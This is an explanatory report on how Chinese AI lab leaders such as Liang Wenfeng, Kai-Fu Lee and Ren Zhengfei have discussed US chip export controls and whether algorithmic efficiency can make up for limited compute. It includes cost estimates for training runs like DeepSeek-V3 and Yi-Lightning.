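# What Chinese AI lab leaders say about compute limits and algorithmic efficiency

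## Compute, efficiency and the US chip restrictions

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, especially Nvidia's. Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, therefore work with fewer and often slower chips than their American rivals. Their leaders have often discussed this, and have disagreed about how far algorithmic efficiency can make up for limited compute. Compute is how much calculation a lab can do, which depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much model capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute.

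The main speakers and their companies are:

- Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer.
- Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, who founded 01.AI in 2023.
- Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, and Justin Lin, Qwen's technical lead at the start of 2026.
- Martin Lau, president of Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.
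- Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and a founder of its spin-off Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.
- Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.
- Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax.
- Ren Zhengfei, founder of Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's inside China.

Chinese AI companies have different interests in the US chip restrictions. Huawei sells chips that replace the restricted US ones, Alibaba and Tencent rent out computing power, and Zhipu and MiniMax have had public shareholders to reassure since January 2026.

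### What a lab uses its chips for

Some of a lab's chips run experiments, which include training small trial models, testing new methods, producing artificial training data and training whole models that never reach the public. Others carry out the final training run, which produces the model that the lab releases. In pretraining, the large first stage of this run, the model is trained to predict text over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The remaining chips do inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. A chip can't do two of these jobs at once, so a popular product can slow down research, and one very large training run can take chips away from experiments that would have improved the next run.

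*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. Its figures for China come from the accounts that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute in a year, with 22.6% going to final runs, and Zhipu had spent $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs. The error bars are wide (without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%), but all three companies spent most of their research compute budget on other work, such as experiments.

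Claims that a model was cheap usually cite the final-run cost, which is the price of the chip time for the one run that produced the model. It excludes failed runs, experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. A lab with only that much to spend could not have paid for the experiments needed to work out how to train the model.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

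training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts the operations each parameter requires for a single token. As the token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes four more operations per parameter. Inference skips this backward step, so it needs only two operations per parameter.

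In a design called mixture of experts, only a small part of the network processes each token, and "active" refers to that part. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a research group that tracks AI computing, counts only the active part.

For a model with 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. In practice a large run gets perhaps a quarter of that, so the job takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, or 70 days on 2,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the final-run cost is $6.7 million. With the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for utilisation and rental price, the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

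Mixture of experts can save a lot of compute per token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token, about one in 33. The efficiency gain is smaller than 33-fold, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion on every token would presumably be more capable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving from mixture of experts at twofold, a figure taken from earlier literature.

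### Effective compute

Multiplying the two quantities gives a lab's effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a rival has 100 units of physical compute and an efficiency of 1. A lab with 5 units needs an efficiency of 20 to match the rival's effective compute (5 × 20 = 100). If the rival then adopts the same methods, its effective compute rises to 100 × 20 = 2,000 units against the lab's 100, which restores the original twentyfold gap.

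A twentyfold gap between US and Chinese labs is realistic. For single training runs in 2025, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of 33. The Denain and Wu figures put OpenAI's research budget at about 23 times Zhipu's and 35 times MiniMax's, over slightly different periods.

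How much an efficiency gain helps a lab against its rivals depends largely on how quickly they copy it, and most Chinese labs make copying easy by publishing their models and many of their methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) emphasizes that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides use the same method. Chinese labs also copy American ones, but this takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months for a new training run.

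Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower much more than the leader. The same Epoch AI essay includes a guess that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. The evidence is thin. One of the better data points is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained.

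The formula treats efficiency as a fixed number, but the gain from some ideas may grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which current models use, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a lenient target and 29 times less at a stricter one, while the gains from a bundle of later refinements stayed about the same at every size. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. If the pattern holds at that scale, some of the most valuable ideas help whoever has more chips more, and a rival with more chips that copies such an idea can end up further ahead than before.

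### Two meanings of "substitute"

"Algorithms can substitute for chips" may mean that efficiency lets a lab match existing capabilities with less compute, or that it lets a lab lead the field without comparable compute. People often offer evidence that labs can catch up this way as if it settled whether they can lead.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods and hardware. The access effect is that the price of any given level of capability falls, so more developers can reach it. In image recognition, training a system to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can get more capability from any given budget. If everyone has the improvements, the largest spender still reaches each new level first. The exception is a task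 with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leader has little room to improve once its accuracy exceeds 99%.

Data on language models fit this picture fairly well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute that major developers needed fell by a factor of 50 for a fixed and rather low score that the best models had already passed by January 2023. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, a real advantage but far short of twentyfold. The data stop in March 2025 and the main results rest on one test, so they don't rule out a later surprise.

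DeepSeek has since reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new small model matched the base version of V4-Pro on the company's internal tests while activating at most 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. That cuts the computation per token to a third or less. This is a clear example of catching up with an existing model using less compute, although the existing model was DeepSeek's own. It does not show that anyone could build a better model than the American ones on a third of the compute.

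The argument that a lab with few chips could still lead is that scarcity forces people to try risky ideas, while a lab whose runs cost many times more has reason to stick with a recipe that works. The usual examples are DeepSeek's inventions in attention and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI points out that testing whether an idea works at large scale itself takes a lot of compute, and that modern language models, scaling laws (measured patterns in how models improve as compute grows) and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Neither the essay nor the formula rules out a breakthrough that changes which lab leads, but it would have to be a large one that the rival couldn't obtain for a while.

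### The US rules from October 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). DeepSeek trained on the H800, which could do as many operations per second as the H100. But thousands of chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and they sit idle when the links are slow. Good engineering can recover some of the lost time.

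In October 2023 the Bureau also restricted the A800 and H800 by setting limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than those chips but fast memory, which suits inference better than training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, a later and stronger version of the H100.

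Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes how the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and changed course three months later. In August 2025 the Bureau approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds, but by then Beijing had raised security objections to the chip.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but since 15 January 2026 it has decided case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China may not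 exceed half of what US customers receive. A separate 25% tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Although Nvidia was permitted to sell the H200 to China, it had sold none there by 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only in August, and that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By late November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, and Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000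 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, for instance in South-east Asia, without importing them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have curbed this, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to buy the chips, wherever it is located, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) noted that officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole. Renting remained largely unrestricted until a rule of November 2026. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, so a count of the chips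 inside China understates how much computing power their labs could use.

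## 2023 and 2024: Liang Wenfeng names the chip ban, Kai-Fu Lee claims cheap training

### Liang in May 2023: 10,000 chips in stock

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, stocked up on about 10,000 A100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that AI labs use) in 2021, a year before the United States restricted them. Liang discussed this in May 2023, while he was setting up DeepSeek, in an interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business news company 36Kr. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), at most five companies in China then had more than 10,000 GPUs, and all of them except High-Flyer were large technology companies.

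Liang said that High-Flyer's collection had grown gradually from a single card, mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. "For researchers, the thirst for compute is never-ending," he said, because researchers who have run small experiments want to run larger ones. He said DeepSeek would need more compute than a company that only wanted to copy ChatGPT, because research takes many experiments and comparisons. A company copying ChatGPT could use public papers and code and need only a few training runs, or just adapt an existing model. This fits the accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu, which spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

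Liang did not mention the US chip restrictions, then seven months old. DeepSeek had its chip stockpile and had yet to train a large model, so it may not have felt a shortage. He was also looking for outside funders and finding venture capitalists reluctant to pay for research. He counted computing power and engineers as DeepSeek's main assets, so he had little reason to dwell on what it lacked.

### July 2024: chips, not money

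Waves interviewed Liang again fourteen months later. DeepSeek had released its V2 model in May 2024 at such a low price that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, when Liang was asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Between the two interviews, the United States had also restricted the H800.

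Liang didn't say how many chips DeepSeek had or needed. ChinaTalk's introduction to the translation cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. That would be five times High-Flyer's known stockpile, and the chips would be faster. If Patel was right, DeepSeek was short of chips compared with the leading American labs but not compared with most Chinese startups. Liang was not raising money at the time and had no chips to sell, so he had less to gain from complaining about the ban than some of the other speakers, though the ban made DeepSeek's results look more impressive.

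Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because of weaker model design and training dynamics (how well a model learns over the course of a run). They might also need twice the training data. Since training compute grows roughly in proportion to data, the two gaps together would mean four times the compute.

This is a gap in algorithmic efficiency, and any shortage of chips comes on top of it. If a lab has a fifth of its rival's chips and a quarter of its rival's efficiency, it has a twentieth of the effective compute. If it caught up completely on methods, it would still have only a fifth. Liang's figures are round guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the two handicaps don't overlap. Although his lab is now famous for efficiency, in mid-2024 Liang thought Chinese labs were less efficient than American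 ones. On his estimate, their algorithms were adding to the disadvantage of having fewer chips. He said that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

In the same interview Liang said that more investment does not equal more innovation, since otherwise the big companies would have monopolised innovation already. This is compatible with his complaint about chips, because a lab with good ideas still gets less out of them if it has few chips. DeepSeek had money, but the ban kept it from buying advanced chips. Liang thought that Chinese companies mostly lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. DeepSeek's new attention method began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months getting it to work. Anyone at the company could use the training cluster to try out an idea without asking for approval, a policy that requires spare chips.

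### How DeepSeek-V2 saved memory and computation

V2 combined multi-head latent attention, which saves memory mainly when the finished model is in use, with a mixture of experts, which saves computation during both training and use.

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The model stores all the keys and values in a memory cache to avoid recomputing them. With long texts and many users, this cache can fill much of a chip's memory and limit how many people the chip can serve at once.

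DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead, as Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) describe in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token by a matrix that shrinks it to one short vector, and caches that vector. Two other matrices can expand the vector into keys and values for all the heads. During inference, the model can merge these matrices with others it already applies, so it never has to compute the full keys and values. The usual way of encoding a token's position would prevent this merging, so DeepSeek put the position into a small separate key that all heads share.

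If a model has *n* heads, each of size *d*, and *l* layers, then it must cache this many numbers per token:

standard attention: 2 × n × d × l

DeepSeek-V2: (4d + d/2) × l = 4.5 × d × l

The second is 2.25/n of the first, so the saving grows with the number of heads. Waves wrote that the method cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. That range is plausible, since the formula gives 13% for a model with 17 heads and 5% for one with 45. For DeepSeek-V3, V2's successor, which has 128 heads, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates 1,152 bytes per token and layer, compared with 65,536 for standard attention. That is under 2% of the usual amount.

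Standard attention is an easy baseline to beat, however. Meta's Llama 3 70B already had groups of eight heads share their keys and values, which reduced its cache to 4,096 bytes per token per layer. That is still 3.6 times as much as V3 needs, although V3 is a much larger model.

DeepSeek reported that its compression method outperformed standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because the compressed vector can hold less information than the full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key explains the improvement, but note that DeepSeek published no experiment isolating its effect.

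The second method, the mixture of experts, was older, but DeepSeek changed it in two ways. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a router sends each token to one or two of several subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek split each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which takes the same computation but allows many more combinations. With 16 experts, two of them active, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the router chooses eight out of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion possible sets. DeepSeek also made a few experts process every token, so that the others needn't each learn the same common knowledge.

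Splitting the network into experts on different chips can leave some chips overloaded and others idle if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek therefore penalized uneven routing during training. This penalty can make the model slightly worse, so for V3 DeepSeek switched mainly to a method that steers tokens away from overloaded experts directly.

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens for V2, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this was slightly above cost. If so, the price is good evidence that inference was cheap, but little evidence of what training cost. He described research on model design as part of the groundwork for scaling up to larger models, and did not present efficiency as an alternative to scale. Since DeepSeek published its methods, rivals with more chips could use them too. Liang accepted this,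 but said that copying takes time and money and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team.

### Yi-Lightning and the $3 million training run

Kai-Fu Lee was more cheerful about scarcity, saying in May 2024 that "necessity is the mother of invention" and that 01.AI squeezed everything it could out of its compute (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*). The company had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the ban, received H100s through its investor Alibaba and added some H800s. Lee was launching a product and closing a funding round at the time, but he admitted that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when OpenAI's GPT-5 came.

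On 16 October 2024 he presented Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's new flagship model. He said that its pretraining had taken 2,000 GPUs, a month and a half and just over $3 million, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). The arithmetic is easy to check:

2,000 GPUs × 45 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million GPU-hours

$3 million / 2.16 million GPU-hours ≈ $1.40 per GPU-hour

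That price is low but believable. At $2 an hour the run would have cost $4.3 million, and Lee put the cost of what he called a production run at $3 million to $4 million. The number of GPU-hours is also believable, since DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for V3. But 01.AI did not publish the number of active parameters or training tokens, so outsiders can't check the claim with the rule of thumb for training compute.

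In *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, Tom's Hardware objected that the numbers did not add up, because 2,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. The correct total is $60 million, which seems to strengthen the objection, but the purchase price is the wrong test for a six-week run. Spread over four years of continuous use, $30,000 per chip comes to about 86 cents an hour before electricity, networking and buildings. Lee later said that 01.AI owned no GPUs and trained in the cloud. This is hard to reconcile with the stockpile Rai reported, but if it's true, the company paid rent for its GPUs.

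The $3 million figure is plausible for Yi-Lightning's final training run, but developing the model cost 01.AI more. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax (22.6%) or Zhipu (12.3%), the total would have been about $13 million or $24 million, before salaries.

Lee compared his $3 million with the $80–100 million that he said OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Part of the difference comes from a year and a half of progress in chips and methods, which lowered the cost of reaching GPT-4's level for everyone. He compared Yi-Lightning's performance with that of a different model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and did not say what that model had cost.

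The performance claim came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Yi-Lightning ranked sixth with a score of 1287, ahead of that GPT-4o version with 1285, according to 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). A two-point lead means that users would prefer Yi-Lightning in about 50.3% of direct comparisons, so the two models were practically tied.

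The votes measure which answers people like, which is related to ability but not the same. On tests with fixed answers, Yi-Lightning did somewhat worse. It scored 83.5% on a programming test, compared with 90.5% for GPT-4o, and 81.9% on a test of following instructions, compared with 87.6%. It was one point behind GPT-4o on difficult science questions and slightly ahead in mathematics. 01.AI said the discrepancy arose because it had paid more attention to its own human evaluations, which measure roughly what the Arena does, than to academic benchmarks.

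Lee concluded from the ranking that 01.AI was five months behind OpenAI, the time from May to October. That estimate is fair for this leaderboard, but by then OpenAI had released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Lee praised o1 at the same event and said that many companies were racing in that direction.

Lee did not expect to shorten the lag. He told TMTPost that others were training with 100,000 GPUs and 01.AI with 2,000, so staying about six months behind was already a good result, and that a breakthrough might take an unprecedented algorithm. This was a more modest claim than those in many headlines about cheap Chinese models.

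### Cheap inference and scarcity as a spur

Lee emphasized the cost of inference more, putting it at 10 cents per million tokens. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that US regulations limited 01.AI's access to GPUs, and that with only 2,000 of them, the team had to figure out how to use them well. His engineers looked for bottlenecks and tried to turn computational problems into memory problems. For example, the system stored calculation results it was likely to reuse, since memory is cheaper than GPUs.

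Yi-Lightning also needed less cache per user, though 01.AI used a different method from DeepSeek. Three out of four layers use only recent tokens. The remaining layers use the whole text, and pairs of them share one cache. 01.AI reported a memory saving of up to 82.8%. This is consistent with a text of 65,536 tokens, about the longest the model could handle, if the local layers use the last 4,096 tokens. The full layers would then need an eighth of the original cache (a quarter, halved by sharing) and the local layers three-quarters of a sixteenth, for a total of 17.2%.

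These savings are real, and a shortage of chips is a strong reason to look for them. But companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper inference, and Google and Meta had published similar attention methods. We can't tell from Lee's account how much of this work 01.AI would have done without the shortage.

By late November 2024, Lee was arguing that chasing scale was a bad business. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier*, a conversation at a 36Kr conference, he said that scaling laws still held but that each further improvement now cost ten times as much. He said GPT-4 had cost $100 million, GPT-5 might cost $1 billion and GPT-6 $10 billion. He didn't think this path suited China, and he told the entrepreneurs in the audience to build applications instead. 01.AI offered Yi-Lightning for this purpose at 0.99 yuan per million tokens.

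### 01.AI gives up large-scale pretraining

At the October launch, Lee had denied rumours that some Chinese startups were abandoning pretraining. He said his company would "never abandon pre-training" and that neither money nor chips would be a problem for China's six leading startups if they had the talent and determination.

Two months later 01.AI broke up its pretraining team. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a 36Kr report that the company laid off all its pretraining algorithm and infrastructure staff in mid-December, and that Alibaba then made them job offers. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said the two companies had agreed on a price for about 60 pretraining staff. Lee denied any sale. On 2 January 2025 Alibaba Cloud and 01.AI announced a joint laboratory, and Lee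 said the staff who wanted to train very large models had moved there.

He explained the decision on 7 January, in an interview published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. 01.AI would still train models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning. He said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, and that buying more GPUs was not the way for a startup to survive. He stressed that he did not doubt scaling laws. In his view, very large models were still useful for training smaller ones, through distillation and synthetic data, and US restrictions made it important for China to have them. So he wanted Alibaba to train the large models while 01.AI built small ones for particular industries.

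01.AI's revenue in 2024 was more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. That would have paid for four runs at $3 million each, yet Lee concluded that the company couldn't keep competing. He could no longer afford the staff, experiments and ever larger training runs it would need. 01.AI is therefore one of the better arguments against treating the cost of a final training run as the cost of competing. It's weaker evidence about the chip ban, because the reason Lee gave was money, which Liang said had never been DeepSeek's problem.

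After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Lee made DeepSeek's models his company's "primary bet" and adapted them for corporate customers. The AI news site The Decoder quoted him as saying that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining a model, and he counted Alibaba, Google, ByteDance and DeepSeek among them. In Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), he predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would dominate the Chinese market.

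That March he also told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind the US but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas, according to The Kathmandu Post (2025). The News International's *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months* reports that in the same interview he called the chip sanctions a "double edged sword" that caused short-term problems but forced Chinese companies to innovate. By then his company, 01.AI, was selling services built on DeepSeek's models, so it benefited from good news about DeepSeek.

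In November 2026, Lee put less weight on the sanctions. He told *Fortune* it was a misconception that export controls were the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less compute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). He said the companies were more frugal because they cared more about profit than about being first to build human-level AI, though he still thought the restrictions had influenced their strategy. He also said American companies had good reasons to spend more, including giving the best researchers enough computing power to experiment. Liang had made much the same point about research in 2023.

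Lee also had a business interest in this message. 01.AI now adapts other companies' open models for business customers and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*). Investors will want to hear that Chinese AI companies care about profit.

Lee now puts Chinese open models six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. In October 2024 he said five months, based on one leaderboard, and in March 2025 he said three months, but only for some core technologies. The three figures measure different things, so they don't prove that the lag has grown, but they also don't support the idea that compute scarcity has steadily reduced it.

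## January 2025 to January 2026: from DeepSeek's low-cost models to the Beijing summit

### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released V3 at the end of December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which builds on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. R1 drew worldwide attention, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

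Many people were struck by a cost that DeepSeek had given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed hourly rental price for an H800. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, which was less than two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. Almost all the rest went into teaching the model to handle longer texts. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, took 5,000 GPU-hours.

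The GPU-hours reported for V3 are believable. The rule of thumb for training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so each chip must have run at about 35% of its usual maximum speed, which is good but not extraordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours and concludes that V3 follows the same scaling laws as other models. But outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens.

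DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from an R1-series reasoning model, and the figure presumably excludes the cost of training that model.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are much higher. Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, again estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, including some H20s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated their cost at roughly $1 billion in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. That is about 180 times the cost of V3's final training run, though the chips can be used for years to train many models.

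A fleet of that size could supply V3's GPU-hours in less than two and a half days, so the final run would have used under 1% of a year's chip time. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu, final runs used 10–23% of research compute. Either DeepSeek used an unusually large share of its chips for experiments and serving users, or it had fewer chips than SemiAnalysis thought.

### How V3 saved chip time

DeepSeek kept V2's compressed attention and small experts in V3 and added several new methods. One was to do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and an H800 can process them about twice as fast. But they are less precise, so DeepSeek used more bits for the sensitive parts of the calculation.

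Another method dealt with the slow links between H800s. V3's experts were on different machines, so tokens constantly had to travel between them. DeepSeek's scheduling system, DualPipe, let the chips calculate while other data was in transit, which avoided most of the waiting. DualPipe was a direct response to the 2022 US rules, but it mainly makes up for slow links, so a lab with H100s would gain less from it.

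DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead at each position, so the model learned more from the same text. DeepSeek reported better test results.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei objected to the popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that American companies supposedly spent. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 was somewhat worse than the leading American models, enough that a model of its quality should need only half the compute. Together these estimates imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year before, so he called its cost "on-trend at best".

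His conclusion also holds under a slightly stricter calculation. Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to 10 months older. Over that period, a fourfold annual decline in cost and the factor of two for quality imply a cost 4.5 to 6.3 times lower. V3 was therefore on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, which fits "a few tens of millions".

The fourfold rate is the weak point in Amodei's argument. In 2020 his team had estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate the expected saving is only about threefold, and V3 looks clearly better than the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since then, but he gave neither a measurement nor Sonnet's exact cost. He was also competing with DeepSeek and campaigning for stricter chip controls.

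Even if he was right, V3 was an important result. Half a year earlier, Liang had estimated that the best Chinese labs might need four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. If V3 was on the American cost trend, DeepSeek had closed most of that gap. Amodei acknowledged that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. DualPipe is a good example. Responding to this general idea, Amodei said that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that its engineers were simply very talented. V3 is weak evidence of what a lab can do with few chips if DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips,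 but the Brookings argument is stronger if it had only a fraction of that number.

Amodei and Brookings also disagreed about what cheaper training means for the controls. Amodei argued that labs spend their savings on training better models, so chips remain just as valuable. He expected the gap between DeepSeek's clusters and American ones to grow much larger with the next generation of chips.

### Cheap reinforcement learning

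DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 to reason. The model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Amodei thought this stage had probably cost DeepSeek very little once it had V3. The method was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models. He predicted this would soon end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

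MiniMax's M1, a reasoning model from 2025, had an even lower headline cost than V3. Its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $0.53 million. But a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) shows that MiniMax had first pretrained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so this would have taken about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. At a quarter of the H800's maximum speed and $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to roughly $4.6 million, nearly nine times the cost of the reinforcement learning, without counting the original model's training.

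### Ren Zhengfei on mathematics and clusters

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a broader claim on the front page of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025. According to the translation in People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025), he said that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that the company used mathematics to make up for physics, "non-Moore's Law approaches" to make up for Moore's law, and clusters to make up for single chips.

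Ren did not go into detail, but the general ideas are familiar. Better mathematics can mean algorithms that need fewer operations or suit a particular chip. Moore's law is the long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip by making them smaller. This is hard for Huawei because the United States restricts its access to chipmaking equipment. One alternative is to stack chips, which Ren mentioned later in the interview. Clustering links many weaker chips so that they work as one system.

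Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Chuang Min-fen reported for the Taiwanese financial news site Anue that the system outperformed Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, so Huawei needed more than five times as many.

Of the methods Ren listed, only mathematics improves algorithmic efficiency. Stacking and clustering add physical compute and require more chips and electricity. Ren counted China's power supply and communications networks among its advantages in AI, but Huawei and its competitors must still make enough chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge told Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, that Chinese AI developers couldn't get enough domestic chips.

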